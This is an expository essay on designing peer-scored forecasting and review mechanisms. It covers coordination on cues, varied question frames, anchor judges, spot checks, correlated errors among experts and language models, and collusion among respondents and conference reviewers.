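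Options that run from low to high would be confusing in a random order, but the organiser can reverse them for half the respondents. Respondents who always choose the first option then match 50% of the time if the organiser draws peers at random. The list should have an even number of options, because an odd-numbered list has a middle option that stays in place when the order is reversed, and respondents who all choose it match every time.

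For numerical answers, the organiser should remove default values. A slider that starts at 50% gives respondents a shared answer to coordinate on, and they can give it without moving the slider. The starting point can also affect honest people. *Anchoring, Activation, and the Construction of Values* (Chapman and Johnson, 1999) describes how random, uninformative starting points sway both people's answers to factual questions and how much they think things are worth. An empty box avoids both problems, while a slider with a random starting point removes the shared answer but may still pull each honest respondent towards a different number. Worked examples in the instructions also need care, because explaining the payment with a forecast of 30% gives all respondents a number they could coordinate on.

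Changing the units can separate round numbers that would otherwise match. Consider a disaster that might happen at some time in the next 74 years. Half the respondents give its chance over the whole period, and the other half give its chance per year. If the annual chance is r and stays constant, the chance over the whole period is

1 − (1 − r)⁷⁴

A respondent who believes the chance is 10% over the period should write about 0.14% a year. Someone who just wants a round number is more likely to write 0.1% or 0.2%, which convert to about 7% and 14% over the period. Neither matches an answer of 10% in the other frame, as long as the organiser doesn't count answers three or four points apart as a match. Other round numbers in the two frames convert to closer values.

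| Round annual answer | Chance over 74 years | Nearby round answer in the whole-period frame |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.7% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 7.1% | 5% |
| 0.2% | 13.8% | 15% |
| 0.5% | 31% | 30% |
| 1% | 52% | 50% |

Respondents who wrote 1% in the annual frame and 50% in the whole-period frame would end up only two points apart. The organiser should therefore check the likely round answers before choosing a pair of units. Switching between percentages and "1 in N" is even less useful, because 50%, 10% and 1% become 1 in 2, 1 in 10 and 1 in 100, which are just as round.

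The annual frame has to allow at least two decimal places. With only one, a respondent who believes the total risk is 10% must choose between annual answers that convert to 7% and 14%. The conversion also assumes a constant risk. A respondent who thinks most of the danger lies in the next twenty years has no single annual figure to give, so the organiser should ask for the constant annual chance that would produce her total. If respondents find that too awkward, the organiser should use different units.

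Reversing the event is simpler. Half the respondents give the chance that the disaster will happen, and half give the chance that it won't. If they all write 10%, the first half's answers imply a 10% chance of disaster and the second half's imply a 90% chance. If they all answer "yes" to a yes-or-no question, the two halves contradict each other. But if they all write 50%, reversal does nothing, because a 50% chance that the disaster will happen is also a 50% chance that it won't.

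Giving respondents different wordings of a question weakens cues that come from the wording. If every respondent reads that a disaster would be "unprecedented", they may all take it as a hint to answer low. But a new wording can describe a different event. "A nuclear war" and "the use of a nuclear weapon in war" sound alike, but a single strike would clearly count as the second and might not count as the first. To check for this, the organiser can ask independent readers whether each of a dozen imaginary outcomes counts under each wording, and drop wordings that get different answers.

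All of these measures depend on which peers the organiser uses for scoring. In the earlier example, round numbers matched 60% of the time. If half the respondents see each of two frames and round numbers never match across frames, drawing peers at random lowers the rate to 30%, and always choosing a peer who saw the other frame lowers it to zero.

### Cues in the content

Shuffling the answer options cannot remove cues that come from their meaning. An estimate of 50% looks like the middle wherever it appears on the screen. "No change" stands out because it describes the present. The first published estimate of a risk is easy to find, and everyone who finds it knows that others can too.

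The card games run by Gneezy and Rottenstreich show how well such cues can survive. Players earned $5 if they chose the same card as their partner. When the cards named two little-known American presidents, James Buchanan and Franklin Pierce, and the Chinese city of Tianjin, 64% of players chose Tianjin, the odd one out. Randomly paired players would match about 47% of the time, compared with 33% if they chose cards at random.

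When the presidents were Abraham Lincoln and George Washington, only 22% chose Tianjin. The rest split almost equally between the presidents, so two players paired at random would match about 34% of the time. Players could still see that Tianjin was different, since 80% of another group chose it when Gneezy and Rottenstreich paid them to pick the odd one out. But the two famous names attracted most players, and neither stood out from the other.

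A content cue may be weaker when there are others like it. If the only published estimate of a risk is 3%, a respondent who wants to avoid the work has an obvious number to copy. If there are three equally well-known estimates, of 1%, 3% and 8%, she has to guess which one her peers will copy. An organiser could point respondents to all three, but giving everyone the same evidence and starting points makes shared error more likely.

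Varied frames also do little against collusion. Two friends who agree to report 10% over the whole period can work out the annual equivalent with a calculator, and two who agree on "Tianjin" can find it wherever it appears in the list.

People can also agree to report the opposite of what they believe. A respondent who thinks the disaster is likely chooses "unlikely" wherever that option appears. If her frame asks about the disaster not happening, she says that this is likely, which the organiser converts into the same false answer. Changing the frame therefore doesn't prevent this strategy. Kong and Schoenebeck proved that no payment rule based on reports alone can always pay more for honest answers than for reversed ones.

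### What varied frames do to honest answers

People who don't want to coordinate may still answer differently when the organiser frames the question differently. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, found that people's probabilities lean towards an equal split among whichever categories the questioner lists. They suggest that people start from an equal split and then don't adjust it enough. The bias was smaller among people who knew more about the subject, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed it.

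To see how much this could matter, suppose a forecaster believes there is a 10% chance of disaster but gives a quarter of the weight to an equal split. The one-quarter weight is illustrative.

| Categories the organiser lists | Equal split gives disaster | She reports for disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Disaster; no disaster | 50% | 20% |
| Disaster; four ways of avoiding it | 20% | 12.5% |
| Four kinds of disaster; no disaster | 80% | 27.5% |

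Her belief is the same in all three rows, but her highest answer is more than twice her lowest. An organiser who uses several frames should therefore divide the possibilities the same way in each. Shuffling and paraphrasing can keep the categories unchanged, but organisers may be tempted to split them when writing a new version of a question.

Adding more frames can also weaken the financial incentive for honest work, because frame effects can make honest answers differ. In the earlier example, cutting the round-number match rate to 30% made honest work the better choice, worth 50 compared with 30 for the round number. But if the frames also reduce the match rate for honest answers from 70% to 45%, honest work is worth only 25 and the round number pays better again.

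A respondent who knows her peer's frame has another reason to depart from her own estimate. If she thinks listing four kinds of disaster has raised her peer's answer, she can earn more by raising hers too. The organiser should hide which frame each peer saw.

None of these experiments tested whether varied frames prevent coordination in a peer-scored forecasting task. The matching games had no true answer, and Fox and Clemen's participants were not paid to agree. Charness and Sontuoso come closest, but they changed what players thought about, not how the organiser put a question to them. An organiser who wants to use varied frames should therefore pilot them.

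### Piloting the frames

Gneezy and Rottenstreich had some people pick any card they liked and then guess what someone else had picked, while others tried to coordinate. They took the picking and guessing method from Mehta and colleagues. An organiser can adapt it by recruiting people who will not take part in the real round, randomly assigning them to three groups, and dividing each group among the frames.

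1. The first group gives honest forecasts for a flat fee.
2. The second group earns a bonus for guessing what people in the first group wrote.
3. The third group earns money only for matching one another. The organiser tells them that the truth of their answers will not affect their pay.

The third group's answers show which answer people would settle on if they ignored the truth and only tried to match each other. Comparing them with the second group's answers helps to show how people chose it. In the game with Buchanan and Pierce, 46% of people guessed that someone else had picked Tianjin, but 64% chose it when they were trying to coordinate. Many players seem to have not only predicted what others liked but also looked for an answer that others would expect them to choose.

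Before looking at the results, the organiser should decide how to convert every answer to one scale, and convert individual answers before averaging them. For example, annual probabilities of 0.1% and 2% average 1.05%, which converts to a 54% chance over 74 years. Converted separately, they become 7% and 78%, which average 42%. Medians mostly avoid this problem, because the conversion keeps the answers in the same order.

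The first group's answers also help to separate frame effects from coordination. Suppose its median is 10% in the whole-period frame and 12% after conversion from the annual frame. The frame then seems to account for about two points. Now suppose people under the real peer-scoring rule give medians of 10% and 7% in the same two frames, and half of those in the annual frame write exactly 0.1%. The frame effect doesn't explain this result, since it would raise the annual-frame median, so coordination is a likely explanation.

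Honest people also round their answers, so the organiser should compare how often people round under peer scoring with how often they round for a flat fee. With 50 people in each group, if 20% of the flat-fee group and 50% of the peer-scored group write exactly 0.1%, the difference is more than three standard errors. A rise from 20% to 30% would be only about 1.2 standard errors, so a pilot of that size could easily miss it.

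Flat pay gives people no reason to work, so they may round out of laziness, which would hide some of the effect of peer scoring. To check for this, the organiser can add a short-range question in the same frames and pay another group for accuracy once the outcome is known. If that group rounds much less than the flat-fee group, the flat-fee answers are a poor guide to how people answer when they make an honest effort.

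The most useful pair of frames is one where honest answers agree after conversion and the third group's answers do not. If the third group's answers still agree across frames, the cue is probably in the content, and another paraphrase is unlikely to remove it.

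## Using experts who are independent of the game and of one another

Rewording a question does little about cues that come from its meaning, such as the first published estimate of a risk. An organiser can make such cues less profitable by scoring respondents against the answer of an *anchor judge*, an expert whose pay does not depend on agreeing with respondents and who therefore has no reason to use the cues.

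An anchor judge has *independence of incentive* because she gains nothing by matching the respondents, but she may lack *independence of error* because her mistakes may be related to theirs. For example, an epidemiologist on a flat fee has no reason to choose a round number just because the respondents might choose it. But if she relies on the same three papers as the respondents, she will repeat any mistake in them, and the organiser will pay the respondents for repeating it too.

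### One honest judge

In *Mantic Monday 11/1/21*, Alexander suggests that an organiser could probably stop teams from converging on "one thousand" by hiring one expert to make an educated guess outside the contest and including it among the teams' answers. Whether this works depends on how much the expert's guess affects respondents' pay.

Using independent experts is most effective in the example of Anna, Bob and Charlie, who win the prize only if all three write the same number. Karger and colleagues assume that one of them is a "good-faith" forecaster who always does the work. If that person is Anna, Bob and Charlie can't win by writing 0, because she won't join in. They can win only by doing the work themselves, which they will do if the prize is large enough and they expect everyone who does the work to reach the same number. They don't need to know who the good-faith forecaster is,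 and the argument is the same for a million forecasters.

Karger and colleagues conclude that honest work is the only remaining equilibrium, which is slightly too strong. If Bob and Charlie both write 0, neither can win by switching alone, because the other's 0 would still prevent the match. But they earn nothing by both writing 0, so they have no reason to coordinate on it.

The argument works because a single dissenter can block the prize. In a tournament scored against the other team's median, one dissenter like Anna has little effect. If she writes 500 million and the other 49 people on her team write 0, the median is 0, and anyone on the opposing team who writes 0 earns the full prize. Scoring against the average would not help much either. The opposing team would do best by writing the average, 10 million, which nobody believes. The organiser therefore has to give the expert far more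 weight in the scoring than one of fifty respondents would have.

### How often to score against the anchor

The following calculation is this text's own, with invented numbers. A respondent wins 100 for a match. With probability q, the organiser compares her answer with the anchor judge's, and otherwise with a peer's. All the peers have agreed to give the same false answer. An honest answer matches the anchor 70% of the time and never matches a peer, while the false answer matches the anchor 10% of the time and always matches a peer. On average, the two answers earn

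honest answer: 70q

false answer: 10q + 100(1 − q)

The honest answer earns more only if q is above 62.5%. If honest work also costs the respondent 20 (a fifth of the prize), q must be above 75%.

This assumes the peers coordinate perfectly. If they are only looking for a round number and find the same one 60% of the time, as in the earlier example, the anchor has to do the scoring two-thirds of the time.

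With the anchor, honesty can earn the group more than collusion even at a lower q. If everybody is honest, each respondent earns 70 − 20 = 50, whoever scores her. If everybody gives the false answer, each earns 100 − 90q, which is less than 50 when q is above about 56%. Between 56% and 75%, a respondent surrounded by colluders still earns the most by joining them, although they would all earn more if everybody were honest. The players in *Trick or Treat* often failed to find the better-paid equilibrium, so 75% is the safer target.

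An organiser who can't use the anchor that often can pay more for matching her. If a match with the anchor pays 500 and a match with a peer still pays 100, honest work is the better choice once q is above 30%.

When there are many questions, the anchor expert may have time to answer only some of them, and respondents must not know beforehand which ones. Once she has answered a question, the organiser can score every respondent against her answer without using more expert time. Respondents then earn nothing by colluding with one another, but the organiser is paying them to predict one person's views, including her peculiarities. If they know that she is pessimistic about pandemics, for example, they will submit pessimistic forecasts.

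The organiser can reduce this problem by recruiting several anchors, keeping their names secret and choosing one at random after the answers are in. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) found a related advantage for a peer-prediction rule they adapted for language models. If the pool of participants and experts is large and varied enough, honesty is approximately an equilibrium even when participants start from different beliefs, because a lie aimed at one person's beliefs no longer benefits the liar.

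Anchor judges also need a reason to do the work, but the organiser can't pay them for being right on an unanswerable question. Karger and colleagues suggest discouraging laziness among forecasters by having outside judges assess their written reasoning for creativity, logical rigour and factual accuracy. An organiser could pay anchor judges on the same basis, or add some short-range questions and pay for accuracy on those.

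### What the superforecaster panel showed

In the June 2021 experiment described earlier, Karger and colleagues scored one group entirely against an anchor, the forecasts of a superforecaster panel, and scored another group on actual outcomes. The five people with the best scores in each group won $100 each. The two groups' median errors were nearly the same.

The panel's median error was −0.87, compared with about −0.5 for both groups, so participants who tried to match the panel had an accurate target. They also seem to have worked about as hard as those scored on outcomes, spending a median of 44 minutes on the survey, compared with 41 for the outcome group and 37 for the controls.

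The group scored against the panel did somewhat worse on the second measure, but the difference is hard to interpret because it may partly reflect how wide people's ranges were. Participants gave five percentiles for each quantity, and the measure adds up the squared distances of all five from the outcome. A forecaster who writes her best guess five times will therefore usually score better than one who has the same best guess but gives an honest range.

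Karger and colleagues paid nobody for matching another participant, so q in the calculation above would be 100%. To test whether an anchor prevents collusion, an experimenter would have to score some answers against peers, let the participants talk and vary how often the panel did the scoring.

### Spot checks without peer scoring

An organiser who has anchor judges may do better to drop peer scoring. Gao and colleagues compared two ways of paying students to grade essays when a teaching assistant can check some of the grades. Under both, a student's pay for a checked essay depends on how well her grade agrees with the assistant's. For unchecked essays, one uses peer prediction and the other pays every student the same amount.

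With flat pay, a respondent doesn't have to think about her peers. In the numbers used above, if the organiser checks a share p of her answers, honest work is worth 70p − 20 and the false answer is worth 10p. Honest work is therefore better when p is above one-third, assuming that the false answer is the best she can do without effort. The threshold was 75% when colluding peers did the rest of the scoring, because the checks had to outweigh the 100 that colluders could earn by matching one another.

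Flat pay with enough checks also makes honest work a *dominant strategy*, meaning it is best whatever the other respondents do. Peer prediction can guarantee that honest work is best only if the others are honest too.

Gao and colleagues proved a general version of this result. Suppose that, if there were no checks and respondents did not mind the effort, they could earn more by coordinating on an effortless cue than by being honest. Then the flat-pay design never needs more checks than the peer-prediction design needs to make honesty the best-paid equilibrium. They showed that rules from a dozen papers, including output agreement and the multi-task rule, meet this condition under fairly natural assumptions. The proof does not cover the original Bayesian truth serum or rules for which the organiser must know the prior.

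Spot checks do have a limit. A respondent who knows that the organiser will check her answer earns 70 − 20 = 50 by working. If some effortless answer matches the anchor m% of the time, the organiser must check more than

20 ÷ (70 − m)

of the answers. This is one-third when m is 10 and two-thirds when m is 40. When m is 50 or more, no amount of checking makes the work worthwhile. If the anchor has published an estimate, respondents can copy it and match nearly every time, so the organiser needs an anchor who has not published one or whose identity is secret.

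Gao and colleagues say that an earlier study by some of them used this flat-pay system in a large class over three years and found that it worked well. They assume that the organiser doesn't mind how much it pays out, which is reasonable for grades or points but less so for money. They also assume that the trusted evaluator may make random mistakes but is unbiased. A teaching assistant grading an essay can come close to being unbiased, but nobody can check whether an expert is unbiased about human extinction by 2100.

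Peer scoring may still be useful when there are too few experts to check a third of the answers. Gao and colleagues describe a design by de Alfaro and others that arranges students in layers. The organiser scores the top layer against trusted evaluators and each lower layer by peer prediction. The top layer's incentive to be honest gives the next layer an incentive too, and so on down. Every student has to know which layer she is in. A few experts can then motivate many respondents, but the experts' biases can also pass down through every layer.

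### How many judges a crowd is worth

Hiring more experts doesn't help much if they make the same mistakes. Suppose n judges estimate the same quantity. Each judge's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have correlation r. Adding up the errors gives n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of rσ², and dividing by n² gives the variance of the average error:

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n

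The average error of m judges with unrelated errors has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the *effective number* of judges:

m = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

When r is 0.3, 20 judges are equivalent to 20 ÷ 6.7, or about 3, independent ones. As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/r, so adding more such judges can't raise it above about 3.3.

| Judges | Effective number when r = 0.1 | When r = 0.3 | When r = 0.6 |
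|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 6.9 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| No limit | 10 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

Averaging cancels only the part of the error that judges don't share. If each judge is typically wrong by 10 percentage points and the correlation between their errors, r, is 0.3, the shared part is typically about 5.5 points. The average of 20 judges is typically wrong by 5.8 points, and the average of 100 by 5.5. If their errors were unrelated, the average of 20 judges would typically be wrong by only 2.2 points.

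Clemen and Winkler (1985) found in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and that the value of each additional source can fall very quickly. The formula above covers the simple case in which all judges are equally accurate and every pair is equally correlated. It accounts only for errors that vary from question to question. If every judge overestimates every risk by 5 points, their average will too, whatever the effective number of judges.

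Judges' errors can have a correlation of 0.3 without much shared evidence. Suppose each judge averages ten equally reliable studies, three famous ones that every judge reads and seven that no other judge reads. Three-tenths of the variance in each judge's error then comes from the famous studies, so the correlation between any two judges' errors is 0.3. If they shared only one of the ten studies, the correlation would be 0.1, and 20 judges would still be only as informative as about 7 independent ones.

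The organiser can't correct for this overlap from the judges' answers alone. *Collective Revelation* (Goel, Reeves and Pennock, 2009) gives an example in which Alice and Bob each see two of three tossed coins, and both honestly report one head and one tail. The coin they both saw could be a head and the other two tails, or the reverse. The organiser can't tell which, even with a third honest report of one head and one tail, but could find out by asking Alice and Bob which coins they saw and how each landed. For the same reason, an organiser should ask experts for their sources as well as their numbers.

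Goel and colleagues say that independent evidence is by far the most stringent assumption behind their payment rule, and that earlier peer-prediction rules also depend on it. When experts' evidence overlaps, there is therefore less reason to expect honest answers, and the average of those answers is also less accurate.

### When a majority is wrong

For yes-or-no questions, the usual argument for asking more people is Condorcet's *jury theorem* of 1785. If each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and their votes are independent given the correct answer, the majority of a large enough group is almost certain to be right. With 21 voters who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right about 97% of the time.

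Correlated errors also limit how accurate a majority vote can be. Suppose each voter is right 70% of the time. On 30% of questions, all the voters copy the same source, which is also right 70% of the time, and on the rest they vote independently. Any two voters' errors then have a correlation of 0.3. A majority vote of 21 people is right about 89% of the time, and an infinite number of voters would be right only 91% of the time. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) gives two conditions for majority voting to work: individuals must do better than chance, and their errors must not be highly correlated.

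A shared bias can make a majority wrong even when votes are otherwise independent. Riley (2015), in *Mechanisms for Making Accurate Decisions in Biased Crowds*, imagines judges of a debate between Harvard students and prison inmates. Each judge picks the right winner 90% of the time if the inmates were better, but only 40% of the time if Harvard was. A majority of three judges is right 97% of the time when the inmates were better and 35% of the time when Harvard was. Adding judges lowers the second figure further, to about 17% with 21 judges.

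Riley shows that the judges' predictions of one another's votes can help identify the right team. If Harvard wins whenever it gets more votes than the judges predicted on average, three honest judges pick the right team about three-quarters of the time overall, compared with two-thirds under majority rule. But a judge who wants her own choice to win can predict that nobody else will vote for it. If all the judges do this, the result is the same as under majority rule. When half the participants were honest and half strategic, one of Riley's rules made 25% to 50% fewer mistakes than majority rule. Including some participants with no stake in the result can therefore help, even if they share the others' bias.

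### Choosing experts who make different mistakes

Good track records don't make people's errors independent. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (Beaumaster and Schrater, 2026) analysed 6,608 forecasters and 497 resolved questions from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament. In groups of three drawn from the most accurate tenth of forecasters, all three members were wrong on 2.95% of questions, compared with the 0.15% expected if their errors were independent. This could happen without copying, since some questions are hard for everybody.

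Beaumaster and Schrater also compared forecasters after adjusting for the difficulty of the questions and each person's accuracy. Pairs who had received the same training, which the tournament assigned at random, were no more likely to be wrong together than pairs with different training. But pairs on the same team, who could see each other's forecasts, were wrong together 1.15 times as often as pairs on different teams. The teams may not have been random, so similar people may have ended up together. Still, this suggests that an organiser should worry more about where experts get their information than about whether they took the same forecasting course. It doesn't show that an epidemiologist and a historian would make the same mistakes, because their careers differ much more than the forecasters' training did.

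An organiser choosing experts for independence of error can look for differences in three things:

- **Evidence.** One expert might use historical records, another laboratory results and another interviews with officials.
- **Training.** People from different disciplines may question different assumptions.
- **Models.** One expert might extrapolate from past disasters, while another works through each step that would have to happen. Two experts who put different numbers into the same computer model share its mistakes.

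These differences may make individual judges less accurate but can still improve the average. The 20 judges above have typical errors of 10 points, with a correlation of 0.3 between their errors. Adding 80 more like them would reduce the error of their average from 5.8 points to 5.5. Adding one outsider would reduce it as much, even with a typical error of 19 points, if her error was unrelated to theirs and the organiser gave her estimate about 8% of the weight.

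An organiser can estimate these figures from questions that have resolved, but experts may not be as accurate or as correlated on a question about 2100. Independence also doesn't help if an expert knows nothing about the question, since someone who picks probabilities at random is independent of everyone but adds only noise.

An anchor who thinks differently can also weaken the incentive for honest work. Suppose honest respondents match an anchor only 45% of the time, instead of 70%, because her methods are unusual. If peers collude, the organiser would have to use her for 89% of the scoring instead of 75%. With flat pay and spot checks, the organiser would have to check 57% of answers instead of 33%. An anchor who shares the respondents' prejudice is easy to match, but scoring against her rewards them for reporting it. Experts who are too different to be good anchors can still be useful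 if the organiser keeps their answers out of the scoring and compares them with the respondents' afterwards.

### Respondents who ask the same chatbot

Experts with different evidence and training may still ask the same chatbot, which can make their average less accurate even if each expert becomes more accurate. Suppose 20 experts and a chatbot each have a typical error of 10 points, and all these errors are unrelated. If each expert moves halfway towards the chatbot's answer, the typical individual error falls from 10 points to 7, but the typical error of the experts' average rises from 2.2 points to 5.1. If the experts' errors already had a correlation of 0.3 with one another, the average would stay about as accurate as before, because averaging was already cancelling less of their error.

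Under peer scoring, people can also coordinate easily by copying a chatbot's answers. If two people who ask it get the same answer 80% of the time, copying is worth 80 by the earlier calculation, compared with 50 for honest work.

Asking different chatbots restores only some of the independence. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often when both were wrong, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

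Kim and colleagues also used some models' answers to grade other models, the way an anchor judge's answers are used to grade respondents. The grading model overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. It also underrated more accurate models.

Majority voting does not solve the problem either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

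Still, a mixture of models can be more useful than copies of the best one. Beaumaster and Schrater had models read transcripts of a card game and work out which of two conventions each player was using for hints. Three copies of the most accurate model all misread the same player 9% of the time. In groups of three different models, the members were less accurate individually, but all three misread the same player only 7.5% of the time. Mixing people and models may help more. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites a study by Abels and Lenaerts in which people were less accurate but more diverse than models, and mixed groups did better than groups of only people or only models.

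There is less evidence about forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three older models from different companies 568 questions that had already resolved on the forecasting site Metaculus. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which by the formula above would make the three worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. But Spiro defined an error as the forecast minus the outcome, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0, so any two forecasters' errors tend to correlate because both include the same outcome. If half the questions resolve "yes" and two forecasters give unrelated random forecasts with a standard deviation of 20 points, their errors have a correlation of 0.86. The 0.77 correlation therefore doesn't show that the models reason alike, and it can be fairly compared with a figure for people only if both are calculated the same way.

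Spiro also looked for signs that chatbots had influenced human forecasters, using 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The Metaculus community's forecasts moved towards those that models later gave, but he found no significant effect once he allowed for the community and the models both moving towards the truth. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size he estimated. He compared forecasts from just before November 2022 with the first ones after 1 February 2023, when few people had had much time to change their habits, so the result is little evidence about forecasters who have since used chatbots for years.

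An organiser can't reliably stop respondents at home from using a chatbot. It is easier to have a few anchor judges work without one, for example in a supervised room with a library of documents. The organiser can also ask the chatbot directly and count its answer as a single source.

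## Deals, bribes and open participation

Honest reporting is an equilibrium under many of the payment rules described so far, which means that a respondent who lies alone loses money. A group that lies together may still gain, because the organiser scores each member partly against the other liars.

Jurca and Faltings, in *Collusion-resistant, Incentive-compatible Feedback Payments*, imagine a website that pays customers for reviewing a plumber. A bad review earns $2.62 and a good one $1.54, but the website pays only if the review matches another customer's. If the others are honest, a customer expects $1.34 for an honest review after good work and $1.60 after bad work, and would expect about a dollar less for lying. But if all the customers agree to write bad reviews, each earns $2.62 every time and the website learns nothing about the plumber.

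### What a group can agree to do

What colluders can achieve depends on when they agree. Jurca and Faltings (2009), in *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful*, show that if respondents compare signals before agreeing on their reports, no payment rule can make honesty strictly better than lying. Suppose a plumber's customer knows that exactly two of the other three customers will write good reviews. One of her two possible reviews may pay more, but it is the same one whether the plumber did good work or bad.

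If customers can only collude before the plumber arrives, the organiser can do more to deter them. In Jurca and Faltings's scheme for four customers, a good review earns $6.29 if exactly two of the other three are good, and a bad review earns $12.37 if exactly one of the other three is good. A customer who disagrees with three matching reviews earns a tiny amount, and all other reviews earn nothing. If everybody writes a good review, nobody is paid, so each customer would earn slightly more by dissenting. Honest customers earn about $1.82 on average.

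Colluders can get round this by taking different roles. If three customers always write good reviews and the fourth always writes a bad one, the three earn $6.29 each, the fourth earns almost nothing, and none of them gains by changing strategy alone. The organiser can break up this arrangement by making the tiny payment for unanimous reviews instead of for dissent. The fourth customer then prefers to join the others, which leaves all four with almost nothing.

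That only works if the colluders can't share money. If the three give the fourth a share of their winnings, each of the four ends up with $4.72. Such *side payments* let a group keep an arrangement that one member would otherwise abandon.

| Who colludes, and how | What the payment rule can still achieve |
|---|---|
| Everyone, after comparing signals | It can't make honesty strictly better than lying |
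| Everyone, with one instruction for all, agreed beforehand | With four or more respondents, honesty can be the only equilibrium in which all behave alike |
| Everyone, with different roles, agreed beforehand | Other equilibria always exist, but each can leave somebody worse off than honesty would |
| At most half, without side payments | Honesty can usually be best for each colluder, whatever the other colluders do |
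| More than half, without side payments | It can't make honesty best whatever the other colluders do |
| All but one, with side payments | Honesty can still earn the group the most, at a very high price |
| Everyone, with side payments | Nothing |

Jurca and Faltings estimated the cost of this protection on 5,000 randomly generated problems. Without side payments, protection cost almost nothing extra while colluders made up less than a third of respondents, but above that share the cost rose exponentially. The organiser needs to know the respondents' prior and roughly how many are colluding, and few organisers know either.

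### How large a group has to be

Colluders are more likely to be a few friends than half the respondents. Han, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Bounded Group Size*, worked out how large a group must be to profit from lying under the original peer-prediction rule. In their version, the organiser compares each respondent's answer with everyone else's and pays the average of the resulting scores. Group members agree on a strategy beforehand but can't share their signals.

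Their example has 100 respondents, of whom two-thirds on average get a "yes" signal. A respondent with a "yes" expects a peer to have a "yes" 80% of the time, and one with a "no" expects a peer to have a "no" 60% of the time. If everybody is honest, each earns 0.627 on average. Now suppose 40 of them agree to report "yes" whatever they see. A member earns 0.92 from each comparison with another member and an average of 0.52 from each comparison with an honest respondent. With 39 of the first kind and 60 of the second, that averages 0.678, so the deal pays. (Han and colleagues print 0.682, which doesn't follow from their own payments.)

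Compared with honesty, a member gains G = 0.293 on each fellow member and loses L = 0.107 on each honest respondent. In a group of k people out of n, the deal pays if

k > 1 + (n − 1) × L ÷ (L + G)

which here means at least 28 people. Han and colleagues proved that no other joint strategy makes a smaller group better off either. Changing the scoring rule from the Brier rule to a logarithmic one raises the minimum only to 29.

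The threshold can be much lower when the evidence is weak. For the chemical test described earlier, which is right 70% of the time, the same formula gives a minimum of five people out of 100. They would all report "no" and would also avoid the cost of the test. The advantage of honesty over lying was only 0.024 in that example, so very few accomplices are needed to make up the loss.

Members may regret the deal once they get their signals. In the group of 40, a member who gets a "no" signal expects 0.484 under the deal, but would have expected 0.52 if everybody had been honest. The group needs at least 45 people for the deal to be as good as universal honesty whatever signal a member gets. Still, the member in the group of 40 has no reason to back out alone, because she expects only about 0.425 if she reports "no" while the other 39 report "yes". With these payments, a member with a "no"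 signal gains by breaking the deal alone only if the group has fewer than 34 people. A group of 28 to 33 therefore needs some way of making its members keep their word, while a group of 35 or more does not.

### What makes strangers keep a bargain

In *Looking for Bidding Teammates*, Xing and Brian (2026) studied collusion at large computer science conferences, where many reviewers have their own papers under review. Reviewers "bid" by telling the conference which papers they would like to review, and software assigns the papers. On public social media, strangers now offer to bid on each other's papers and give them high scores.

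In the model, the partners find each other, reveal which papers are theirs, bid, and write their reviews. Suppose an inflated review raises the author's payoff by 100 and lowers the reviewer's by 30 because of the effort and risk (these numbers are invented). If both partners inflate their reviews, each gains 70. But a reviewer who writes an honest review instead is better off by 30, whatever her partner does. Making publication more valuable doesn't change this, because whether her own paper gets a high score depends on her partner's decision.

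In a one-time deal, both partners can foresee this, so neither expects an inflated review. Neither would then bid or reveal a paper, and nobody would advertise for a partner. Yet Xing and Brian report that the advertisements reappear every submission cycle.

Their explanation is that the deal is rarely a one-time deal. Major conferences have deadlines two or three months apart, authors always see their own reviews, and a group chat remembers who cheated. If partners end the relationship at the first betrayal, cooperation lasts when

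δ ≥ c/b + d/(ρb)

where b is the value of an inflated review, c the cost of writing one, d the cost of a bid, and ρ the chance that a bid leads to an assignment. The weight δ that a partner puts on the next round combines her patience with the chance that the relationship survives. If a bid costs 2 and succeeds half the time, δ has to be at least 0.34 in the example.

Deals are easier to sustain when reviews take less effort to write. In a simulation by Xing and Brian, 68% of agents could sustain collusion when they wrote reviews by hand, and 92% could when a language model helped. The percentages depend heavily on how much the simulated agents differ in the value they put on publication, but the direction of the change doesn't.

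### How random assignment hides cheating

Partners can see each other's reviews but not each other's bids, so a colluder whose partner doesn't turn up as a reviewer can't tell whether she bid and lost or never bid. A colluder who drops partners after one miss will lose many who did bid, but one who waits too long gives a cheat several rounds of favours and gets nothing in return.

In the simulation, colluders who hid their bids among genuine ones, passed favours round a ring and manipulated the software's matching scores got the assignment they wanted 67.3% of the time. With that success rate, a faithful partner misses three times in a row only about 3.5% of the time, so three misses are good evidence that a partner is cheating. When the conference randomised part of the assignment, the success rate fell to 31.1%, and a faithful partner would miss three times in a row about 33% of the time.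 Xing and Brian calculate that colluders would then have to wait for at least seven misses before dropping a partner, or they would drop too many faithful ones. But waiting for more than five would make cheating profitable, so no rule satisfies both conditions. Honest reviewers' assignments still kept 96.8% of their original match quality.

Forbidding two people to review each other's papers was much less effective. The same colluders still succeeded 66.5% of the time because their ring didn't rely on direct exchanges.

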